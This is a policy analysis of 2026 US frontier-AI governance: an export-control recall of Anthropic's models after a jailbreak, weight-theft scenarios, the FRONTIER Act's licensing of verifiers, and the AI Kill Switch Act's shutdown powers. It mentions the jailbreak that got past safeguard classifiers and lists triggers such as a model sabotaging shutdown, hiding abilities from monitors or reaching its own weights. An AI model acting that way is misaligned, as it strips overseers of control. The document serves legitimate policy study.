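The evidence on the severity of this jailbreak favours Anthropic. Most of it comes from the company or an expert it had chosen, but the government published no technical evidence. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

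The government has a better argument about precaution. Anthropic itself had said that the unrestricted model was too dangerous for general release, and a tester got past part of the barrier within two days, so it was reasonable to worry that someone else would get further. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that nobody can "un-export" a capability after it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. Both sides also agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the models down and that it didn't do so until it received the letter.

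### Why one letter was enough

Lutnick had to write only to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 through their clouds, but under agreements with Anthropic, and access ended there too.

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse that inspectors can visit, and that a cloud service has none. This is a fair criticism of the attempt to sort users by nationality, because foreigners can use a VPN to hide their location and Americans can forward the model's answers abroad. But the servers that held the weights were a chokepoint for the model as a whole, so Anthropic could cut off all users even though it couldn't reliably cut off only the foreign ones.

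The recall was complete only if no other copies of the weights existed. Nobody knew of any, and there probably were none. But if a foreign intelligence service had been running a copy, the people in Washington who ordered the recall would have seen no difference that Friday evening.

### The same order after a theft

If a foreign state had copied the weights on release day and kept them secret, its hackers would have continued using both models after American banks and allied governments lost access on 12 June. Foreign military intelligence would then have been among the few remaining users, although the regulation that Lutnick cited exists to keep technology away from it.

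If Fable 5 needs about as much hardware as the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, one rented server running a stolen copy could have made about 155 full-length attempts to break into corporate networks during the 18 days, for about $16,000 in rent. The order would still have kept the models from every other state and from criminals without a copy, but officials who didn't know about the theft would have overestimated its effect.

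A criminal group with a stolen copy of the weights would not have needed Amazon's jailbreak, because its copy would have had no classifiers to get around. The letter would not have applied to the group, because Lutnick had addressed it to Anthropic, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have covered anyone who exported the weights. Other laws would still have made the theft a crime, and Commerce could have sent similar letters to cloud companies that might be hosting the stolen model, but only if it knew which companies to write to.

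If someone had posted the weights publicly, the order would have cut people off from the version with safeguards and monitoring, while anyone with enough hardware could have downloaded and run the version without them. A foreign security team that had lost Fable 5 without notice would have had to choose between a leaked copy and a weaker model. The government presumably wouldn't have kept the order in place for long once it knew about the leak, because the model would obviously still have been available.

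In any of these situations, Anthropic's fix would have reached its customers but not the thief. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Every customer got the classifier when Fable 5 came back.

### What defenders lost

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter urging the government to lift the order. They argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders and that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at finding flaws. The second claim weakens the first, because a defender who can do the same work with another model hasn't lost much.

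Both claims can be partly true because they fit different models. Fable 5 was no better at hacking tasks than Opus 4.8, which stayed available, so most security teams could switch to that. Mythos 5 was much better, and its users were the vetted defenders. They had been able to use it for only three days, which limits the immediate harm but also means they had hardly started using it.

If the model were stolen, each day without it would do more harm to defenders, because an attacker would be looking for the same flaws with the same tool. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which restored access for a list of trusted institutions, would then be a better example to follow than the original order. But it came 14 days after the order, and the institutions on the list were American. When the order ended on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international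 partners. A government that expected thefts could agree on such a list in advance and exempt the institutions on it from the start.

### Engineers on the wrong side of the order

The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Deemed exports matter most here, because an engineer who works directly with the weights has access to the technology itself. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

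It is hard to say how many people this affected. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers out of their own models. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the order didn't cover citizens or lawful permanent residents, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other.

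To improve a safeguard quickly, a company has to attack its own model repeatedly and see what gets through. The order barred foreign employees from this work. Lutnick exempted them on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For the last four days, they could work on Mythos 5 but not on Fable 5, although the two have the same underlying model. Anthropic hasn't said whether these restrictions delayed the repair.

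After a theft, the company would need its foreign employees even more. Investigators would want to check whether a suspicious service is running a stolen copy by comparing its answers with the original model's, and an order like this one would keep some of them from using the original. Commerce could avoid the problem by exempting vetted staff in the first letter. A foreign employee may be the thief, or may be under pressure from a government that wants the weights. Background checks and limits on who can copy the file deal with that risk more directly than a ban by nationality, and they also cover citizens, who can steal weights too.

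### Whose compliance did it prove?

Spencer Fane describes the episode as a proof of concept for how the administration can regulate AI. It did show something new, since Anthropic took a product away from hundreds of millions of people less than five hours after receiving the letter, whereas Meta could not get LLaMA off the internet in a month of takedown requests. Other companies noticed, and on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request.

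Critics reply that the order restrained only people willing to comply with it. "Criminals don't care whether they're allowed to export something from the U.S.," Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan. CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States, points out that the order can't reach Chinese models either, and that they will probably match Fable 5 within months. Graylin and Rosenwasser present Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released the day after the order, as the market's response to it. But a model can't be trained in a day, so the timing is better evidence of quick marketing than of any effect of the order.

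The critics are right about stolen copies. The government tested its power on a company that had American offices and staff and was preparing to go public. Such a company was likely to comply even with an order it considered unjustified. The result shows that the government can switch off a model when a company like that is the only holder, but not what would happen if a holder ignored the order or never received one.

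But the critics underestimate what the order could do in an emergency. Most people who might misuse a frontier model don't have a stolen copy and never will. If someone found a jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos's capabilities, a recall would stop all of these people at once. That would be worth doing even if one foreign state had the weights, but it would be much harder to justify if dozens of criminal groups had them.

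Using the power also gives other countries a reason to escape it. A week before the order, the administration issued a memorandum meant to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the government then made Anthropic do just that to American allies. Woodward and Rogoyski advise such countries to negotiate guarantees of access, keep open models in reserve and run more of their AI on systems they control. A country might also reasonably ask for its own copy of a closed model. Nobody could then cut it off with a letter to Anthropic, but thieves would have another copy to target, and the next recall would need that country's cooperation.

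## The FRONTIER Act and licensing: rules for developers, and holders who have no licence

The June order relied on an export law that Congress had not designed for AI models. LawAI, a legal research group, criticised the government for improvising with such powers and urged Congress to legislate. On 23 July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House, which would give the government powers designed for AI. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists the bill as H.R. 9925, with three sponsors from each party. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader June draft that also covered workforce training and international standards.

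### What the Act licenses

A licence here means permission that a government can refuse or take away. *Certified Safe* proposed one for each frontier model. A government can also license companies, as it does with banks, or require a licence from anyone who possesses something dangerous. The FRONTIER Act licenses the organisations that check the largest developers, but not models, developers or holders of model weights. A state similarly licenses accountants without approving the products of the companies they audit.

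The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold as the AI Diffusion Rule. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers of developer depend on the company's finances over the previous three years, and each tier carries the duties of those below it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office.

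| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | any | a public report on each new model, and reports of serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | a published safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

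A company has to pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier, so a start-up that spent $5 billion on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

The public report is due when a developer "deploys" a new model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Giving third parties access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. This definition would have helped with the dispute over when Anthropic deployed Mythos. Partners who used the model to search their own software for flaws were doing more than evaluating it, so Anthropic's duty would probably have begun when the first partner got access, weeks before the announcement. Anthropic could have delayed publication if the partners had promised confidentiality, but the Commerce Department would have received the report immediately.

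Each large developer writes a framework that sets out how it identifies catastrophic risks, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and secures its weights. The framework must meet minimum requirements from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces penalties of up to $1 million a day.

Registration is the closest the Act comes to licensing developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model until it has paid a fee and filed a statement of who owns and runs it. But the Act gives officials no grounds for rejecting a truthful, complete filing. The blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* welcomes the public register because people would finally see who operates at frontier scale. However, the register would show only the companies that had trained frontier models lawfully, and would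 omit anyone operating a stolen one.

### The verifiers

To get a licence as a verifier, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing whether a developer's precautions are adequate. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Those risks include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because the model helped someone make a weapon or escaped its developer's control.

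A verifier must report at least every six months and can see unredacted records. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the verifier has another week to judge whether that is enough. The verifier can't stop a release itself, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can issue an emergency order.

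In Capitol Releases, a collection of congressional press releases, Andrew Freedman of the group Fathom argues that fixed rules would go out of date and favours a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The Act requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning. But the Act also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Developers choose and hire their own verifiers, so a lenient verifier could still attract more business.

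The government would also need enough skilled staff to judge the verifiers' plans. One critical post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, raises the concern that it may not have them. The Act says who appoints the Under Secretary but provides no budget beyond the registration fees, which pay only for registration.

### Tests before release, and informal licensing

In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had questioned Meta about LLaMA, proposed regulating models more directly through the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Act would require a developer whose model crossed a computing threshold to submit it to the Department of Energy for testing before putting it on the market.

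Mandatory testing amounts to licensing only if the tester can block a model. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a separate proposal on these grounds. Under that proposal, the government must evaluate each model but can't block it, and the developer may go ahead if the evaluation runs late. How much such a rule restrains developers depends on how fast the evaluators work.

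President Trump signed an executive order that sets up voluntary government reviews of advanced AI models. The order, which Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported on 2 June, came a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. Developers can give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release, and agencies assess the models' hacking abilities through a classified process, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that the order explicitly rules out mandatory approval. Only the participating companies would learn the details of the review, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

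The administration was soon deciding who could use new models anyway. It imposed the licence requirement on Anthropic on 12 June, and two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, regards this as formalising government approval for frontier models.

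That seems mostly right about GPT-5.6, since a company that waits 12 days for permission is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. It fits Anthropic less well, because officials raised no objection before the release and acted only afterwards. Neither company had the safeguards that make a licence tolerable, such as published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. In August a group of senators wrote to the administration to ask which legal powers it meant to use to restrict models, and whether it would again use export controls against foreigners inside the United States (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

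### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the Act, wanted a committee to take it up in September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but the full House had not voted on any of them.

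Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though he and Trahan are still talking. The July text would have stopped states from making their own rules on frontier-AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place and still relies on independent verifiers.

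Two stronger proposals now compete with the FRONTIER Act. Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Two weeks earlier, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in early December.

| Measure | What happens before release | Must the government approve the model? |
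|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | tests by the Department of Energy | it must at least test the model first |
| Executive order, June 2026 | voluntary tests | no |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | the developer publishes a report | no |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | independent verifiers assess the model | yes |
| SAFE AI Act, draft of late 2026 | government staff test the model inside the company | the Secretary of Commerce can block it |

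Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. The White House is already acting without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### What the Act requires of a thief

None of these measures includes a licence that a thief could apply for. The FRONTIER Act's definitions show most clearly how a stolen copy falls outside the rules, because each one describes something that a developer does but a thief does not.

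Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals an unreleased model and keeps it secret. The service isn't the model's developer, because it didn't train the model, and it hasn't deployed the model, because it hasn't made it available to anyone else. The real developer hasn't deployed it either, because having a file stolen doesn't count as making it available. So no public report on the model is due, although people whom the service might attack would have good reason to want one. The Commerce Department would hear about the theft only if the developer discovered it.

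A criminal group that sells copies of a model makes it available to third parties, but the duty to publish a report falls on the developer. A prosecutor could try to argue that the group became a developer when it retrained the model to remove its refusals, since the Act counts the computing power used in the original training run towards a model's total. The argument probably fails, because the Act also says that a frontier developer must have used that much computing power itself, and the group used very little. If the argument succeeded, the group would have to publish a report listing the languages the model supports and a way for the public to get in touch.

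A thief is even less likely to meet the financial tiers. Retraining a stolen trillion-parameter model costs perhaps $3,000, so a thief would have to do it more than 300,000 times in three years to spend the $1 billion that makes a developer "large". Even if thefts became common, the Under Secretary couldn't lower the thresholds, because the Act allows only increases.

After a public leak, people who downloaded the model would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, just like people who lawfully download an open model. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), a Senate bill, has the same limit. It defines deployment as the developer providing access "outside the custody of the developer", which excludes a copy that someone else removed from custody.

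The Act would still be of some use after a theft. It lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment of a very large developer after a serious incident. It also lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, so a security researcher who found a stolen model for sale could send in the evidence. The Act also covers risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, so a verifier could object to poor security before the developer released anything.

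### Why regulate companies?

The sponsors had good reasons to base most duties on company size. A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, says that tying coverage to research spending lets smaller firms build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Obernolte said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill focuses on the largest developers and the most advanced models.

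Rules for companies also cover risks that a rule about released models would miss. For example, the Act requires large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. A company's habits and controls also change less often than its models, so a regulator that checks how Anthropic tests all its models doesn't have to start again with every new version of Fable.

However, the approach depends on spending being a reasonable guide to how dangerous a company's models might be. That holds as long as a company has to spend billions to get a frontier model, but theft lets people get one for far less. In the earlier example, a criminal operation spends an average of $4 million per successful theft and gets a model that cost $500 million to develop. The more cheaply people can steal weights, the less a list of big spenders helps identify who has dangerous models.

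A rule about models could in principle work better. It could ban anyone from running or selling a certain model without approval, as drug laws ban the sale of an unapproved medicine whoever sells it. Most thieves would ignore this too, but legitimate businesses might obey it, as they generally did with Meta's licence after the LLaMA leak. A mid-sized software firm that bought suspiciously cheap access to a frontier model would break no rule in the FRONTIER Act, but a rule about the model itself would give the firm's lawyers a reason to ask where the model came from.

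Such a rule would also be more burdensome, because unless it exempted published models, universities and small firms that download them would need permission too. Congress could instead keep the company tiers for audits and frameworks and add a narrow ban on knowingly running stolen weights. This would avoid burdening small developers and still give the government a rule to enforce against other holders.

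### Laws that do reach a holder

Part of that ban exists already. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, or to buy or possess one knowing it was stolen. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or 15 if the person meant to benefit a foreign government. A developer can also sue for damages. These laws apply to a gang with one server as much as to a large company, so in this respect they are broader than the FRONTIER Act.

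The first difficulty is showing what the holder knew. Someone who buys access to a powerful model with no refusals can say they thought it was a modified open model. Sellers will presumably encourage that belief by renaming the model. After a public leak, the weights may also no longer be a secret, which would give later downloaders a good defence even if they knew where the file came from.

Computer-crime law has a different gap, because it punishes breaking in, not possessing the file. It may not cover every insider either. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for money, because the officer was entitled to use the database. An employee who copies weights they are allowed to open at work might escape a hacking charge for the same reason, but not a trade-secret charge.

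The ordinary law on stolen goods is not much help either. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer, uploaded Goldman Sachs's trading code to a server in Germany before leaving for another firm. In 2012 an appeals court threw out his conviction, partly because it did not consider the uploaded code "goods". It also held that the trade-secret statute did not protect software the bank never meant to sell. Congress extended the statute to such software the same year, which matters for AI developers because they don't sell their closed weights.

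Export law applies to people who knowingly handle an illegally exported item. But because the government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and its classification for model weights, prosecutors would first have to show that sending the stolen model abroad required a licence.

Theft may be easier to prove than it looks if investigators can obtain the suspect's file. A thief who retrains a model lightly leaves most of the weights close to their old values, so an expert could compare the two models directly. Investigators who can only send questions to a suspicious service have much less evidence. Investigators also need to be quick. Prosecutors say Google engineer Linwei Ding began uploading confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure in May 2022. They charged him 22 months later, in March 2024. A frontier model stolen when the uploads began would have lost its lead over open models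 long before the charges.

Ding lived in California, where the police could arrest him. American trade-secret law can also apply to foreigners abroad if part of the crime took place in the United States, as it would if they copied weights from an American server. But prosecutors still have to get the defendant into court. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies and stealing trade secrets, and none has stood trial. A state that keeps its copy secret therefore has little to fear from any of these laws. They work best against insiders and buyers with businesses in countries that cooperate.

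### Licences to possess

Governments regulate the mere possession of dangerous pathogens and nuclear material. An American laboratory has to register before it keeps certain pathogens, such as the Ebola virus. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and the laboratory has to keep an inventory and report losses. Having such a pathogen without registering is a crime, so prosecutors don't need to prove how the holder got it. A similar licence for frontier weights would remove much of the difficulty of proving what a holder knew.

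Nuclear inspectors also use inventories to detect theft. They add what a plant received to what it started with, subtract what it shipped, and compare the result with what is there. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15. It should have 105. If inspectors find only 97, then 8 kilograms are missing, about the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency considers enough for a bomb. Measurement errors limit the method, because in a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms.

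An inventory of weights can usefully show that a developer has lost track of a disk or made a copy it never recorded, but it can't show that no one else has the model. Suppose a developer has three authorised copies, makes no more and sends none away. At the end of the month it will still have three, even if a thief has copied one of them. More careful counting wouldn't reveal the theft, because nothing is missing.

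Pathogens fall somewhere in between. A thief could take a drop from a vial, grow more, and leave the vial on the shelf. That is one reason laboratories also control who enters the room. Inventories of physical things can also fail. In 2014, workers clearing out a government storeroom in Maryland found vials of smallpox from the 1950s that nobody knew were there.

A ban on possessing a file can be useful even if the file is easy to copy. Many countries ban possession of images of child abuse, and courts do convict people who have them. But those images are illegal for everyone, while a terabyte of weights on a rented server may well be a lawful open model. A cloud company could ask customers for a licence before they ran a closed frontier model. To catch customers who lied about which model they were running, it would have to inspect what was on their servers, and hospitals and banks would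 understandably object.

A licence requirement for possession would also become much harder to enforce after a public leak. Thousands of people might download the model within days, some of them researchers trying to build defences. A government could prosecute a few of the people who downloaded it, offer an amnesty for deleting the file, or exempt leaked models. An exemption would be the most realistic option, but a thief could then make possession legal by posting the weights.

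### Costs that only the licensed pay

Thieves avoid the cost of complying with the rules, but that direct cost is small for very large developers. Suppose one spends $50 million a year on audits, verifiers and the staff who deal with them. The smallest company in that tier spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so compliance would add about 1.5 percent to its spending. A thief saves far more by not paying for training.

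That saving could support a very cheap service. In the earlier example, a rented server running a stolen trillion-parameter model processed text for about $1 per million tokens, while Anthropic charges $25 to $125 for Mythos Preview. If a stolen copy of Mythos needed no more hardware than that, a gang could charge $5 per million tokens and still make a good profit. Most companies would be wary of such a supplier, so it would mainly attract people Anthropic would ban. A foreign cloud company that sold the model under a new name, beyond the reach of American courts, would be a more serious competitor.

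Delay probably costs a developer more than audits do. Suppose a new model would have a four-month lead over open rivals, and a licensing review takes two months. If the rivals keep to their schedule, the developer loses half the time in which it could charge for having the best model. Someone who stole the weights before the review could use them throughout it.

Even the voluntary 30-day review gives such a thief another month in which customers and most defenders don't have the model. Reviews can still be worthwhile, because testers may find a dangerous flaw and most potential attackers won't have a stolen copy. The June order also sets up a clearinghouse for government and industry to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities, so officials could share what the model finds while they are still testing it. A licensing law could go further and let vetted hospitals, banks and software maintainers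 use a model during its review, which would shorten the thief's head start over them.

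## The AI Kill Switch Act: shutdown and recall when copies exist elsewhere

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, the day the FRONTIER Act appeared. Unlike a licensing review, which takes place before people get a model, a shutdown order stops one they already use.

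### What the bill requires

The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. A company has duties for such a system if it operates the system or a product built on it, offers it to others through an API or a similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would work out the detailed rules.

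Each covered company would need the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the whole system. The agency would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

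- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

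None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing.

A company would have 48 hours to ask theRetary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for an order, which is strange for an emergency power.

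Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the larger penalty would be about 15 percent of its daily revenue. A company might pay even that much for a week or two to keep its best product on sale. The government could also go to court to force it to comply.

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face intrusion and the June suspension of Anthropic's models. The bill's text doesn't fit either event very well. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the intrusion began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. In June, officials were worried about a jailbreak, and nobody had died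 or lost $100 million. Fable 5 was doing what its user had asked, though one could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer didn't intend.

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the U.S. House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended. If it lapses, Lieu will be better placed to try again, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the House from January.

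### How a shutdown works

A hosted model runs as many separate jobs, each a program that has loaded the weights into the memory of a group of chips. Customers send requests to a gateway, which checks each customer's key and passes the request to a job with room for it.

To shut the model down, the developer first sets the gateway to refuse requests and revokes the keys. It then stops the jobs, which clears the weights from the chips' memory. The weights are still on disk, so the developer could restart the model by loading them again.

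Agents can take more work to stop. An agent is ordinary software that sends the model a description of the situation, carries out the action the model returns, and repeats. When the model stops responding, the agent has no next step. But any program the agent has already started on another machine keeps running, so staff may also have to cut network connections and cancel the passwords the agent was using.

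OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A job serving 1,000 agents at 100 tokens a second each could produce up to 3.5 million more tokens in that time. Those tokens could do some harm, but 35 seconds is much shorter than the several hours Anthropic needed in June. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and OpenAI's staff did not learn of the Hugging Face intrusion for several days, so a faster switch would have helped much less than earlier detection.

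A company subject to an order under the Kill Switch Act would have to preserve the model's weights and records. Investigators need them to find out what went wrong, and might later compare the weights with a suspected stolen copy. Even a perfectly executed shutdown would therefore leave as many copies of the weights as before.

### Shutdown powers in other laws and proposals

The version of the FRONTIER Act that reached the U.S. Congress in July would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power, but the Secretary could use it earlier, when a catastrophic risk is imminent and before the model has hurt anyone. An order could also restrict a developer's internal use of a model, including an unreleased one.

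The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, that would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, so a developer could lose a model for six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably deter a rich company's managers more than a daily fine.

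This procedure would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce could not use export law for that purpose again, as it arguably did in June.

California has only recommendations so far, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced on 18 November. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have independently verified plans for shutting down their models. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state would use the shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to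 work with them on "real shutdown authority". The July text of the FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't have prevented such a law, because shutdown powers were not among the state rules it barred.

The European Commission already has such a power. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has let it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the Kill Switch Act's highest penalty.

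The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are products built on models. Withdrawal stops a product from reaching more customers. Recall means getting it back from customers, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer that hosts its model can disable it for everyone, but can't be sure of getting back weights that a customer holds.

| Measure | Who gives the order | When | Status in early December 2026 |
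|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | after a covered incident | in a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | when a catastrophic risk is imminent | sponsor has outlined changes but not published a new text |
| California's recommendations | state officials | in an emergency, if the company won't act | no bill yet |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | where necessary and appropriate | in force since 2 August 2026 |

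Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, when that is justified and what it would shut off. The proposals attempt to answer the first two questions but hardly address which copies of a model an order should cover.

### SB 1047 and the copies a developer controls

California's 2024 bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a large model. The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself if "controlled by a developer", and any modified versions that a developer controlled.

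Developers of open models had objected that they could not shut down copies other people had already downloaded, and amendments during 2024 made clear that they wouldn't have to. This was fair, since a company shouldn't be punished for failing to do the impossible. But it also meant that a developer whose weights had been stolen could stop its own servers and truthfully report a full shutdown, even if the stolen copy was still running.

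A second, less famous shutdown requirement in SB 1047 applied to operators of large computing clusters, who would have needed the ability to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models. This could have stopped a stolen copy, because it worked on the computers regardless of who owned the model. However, the duty applied only to customers who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, which meant more than 10^26 operations. An H200 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a server with eight of them would need about 400 years to reach that threshold, and a gang renting one such server would have been far below it. The 4,600 chips in the earlier example of a state running thousands of agents could reach it in about eight months, so a customer of that size might have been covered.

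Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 but agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Two years later, after a series of incidents with rogue AI, he revived the bill's idea of a kill switch in an executive order (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His summary of the November recommendations again describes companies shutting down "their models".

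### One order and three sets of copies

If Homeland Security orders a developer to shut down a model under the Kill Switch Act, the developer can stop its own copies in seconds or hours. The agency must then verify the shutdown through an audit, an inspection or the system's records. A careful inspector would also ask about backups and copies on research machines.

Cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also hold copies. A partner that earned $500 million from the model would be a covered company, so the Secretary could write to it directly. A partner that earned less would have no duties under the bill, but the developer could use its contract with the partner to end access, as Anthropic did in June.

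Copies on a customer's own premises are harder to stop, especially if the customer keeps them off the internet for security. A shutdown signal can't reach a disconnected machine, so someone has to call the customer and trust them to shut it down, or go there in person. The developer can prepare for this by encrypting the weights and requiring a new key every day. If the developer stops issuing keys, the model stops within a day. Some customers would refuse this because it lets a company or a government turn off something they depend on.

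Daily keys might also stop a thief who steals only the encrypted file, because refusing the key disables that copy too. But the weights have to be decrypted in a chip's memory before the model can run. A thief who copies them from there, or who steals an unencrypted version from the developer, doesn't need the key.

The Kill Switch Act has no provision for such a copy. The agency must consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available" when it updates the definitions, and the Act lists a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as an example of lost control. But theft of the weights by a person is not a covered incident, and a thief would rarely be a covered company.

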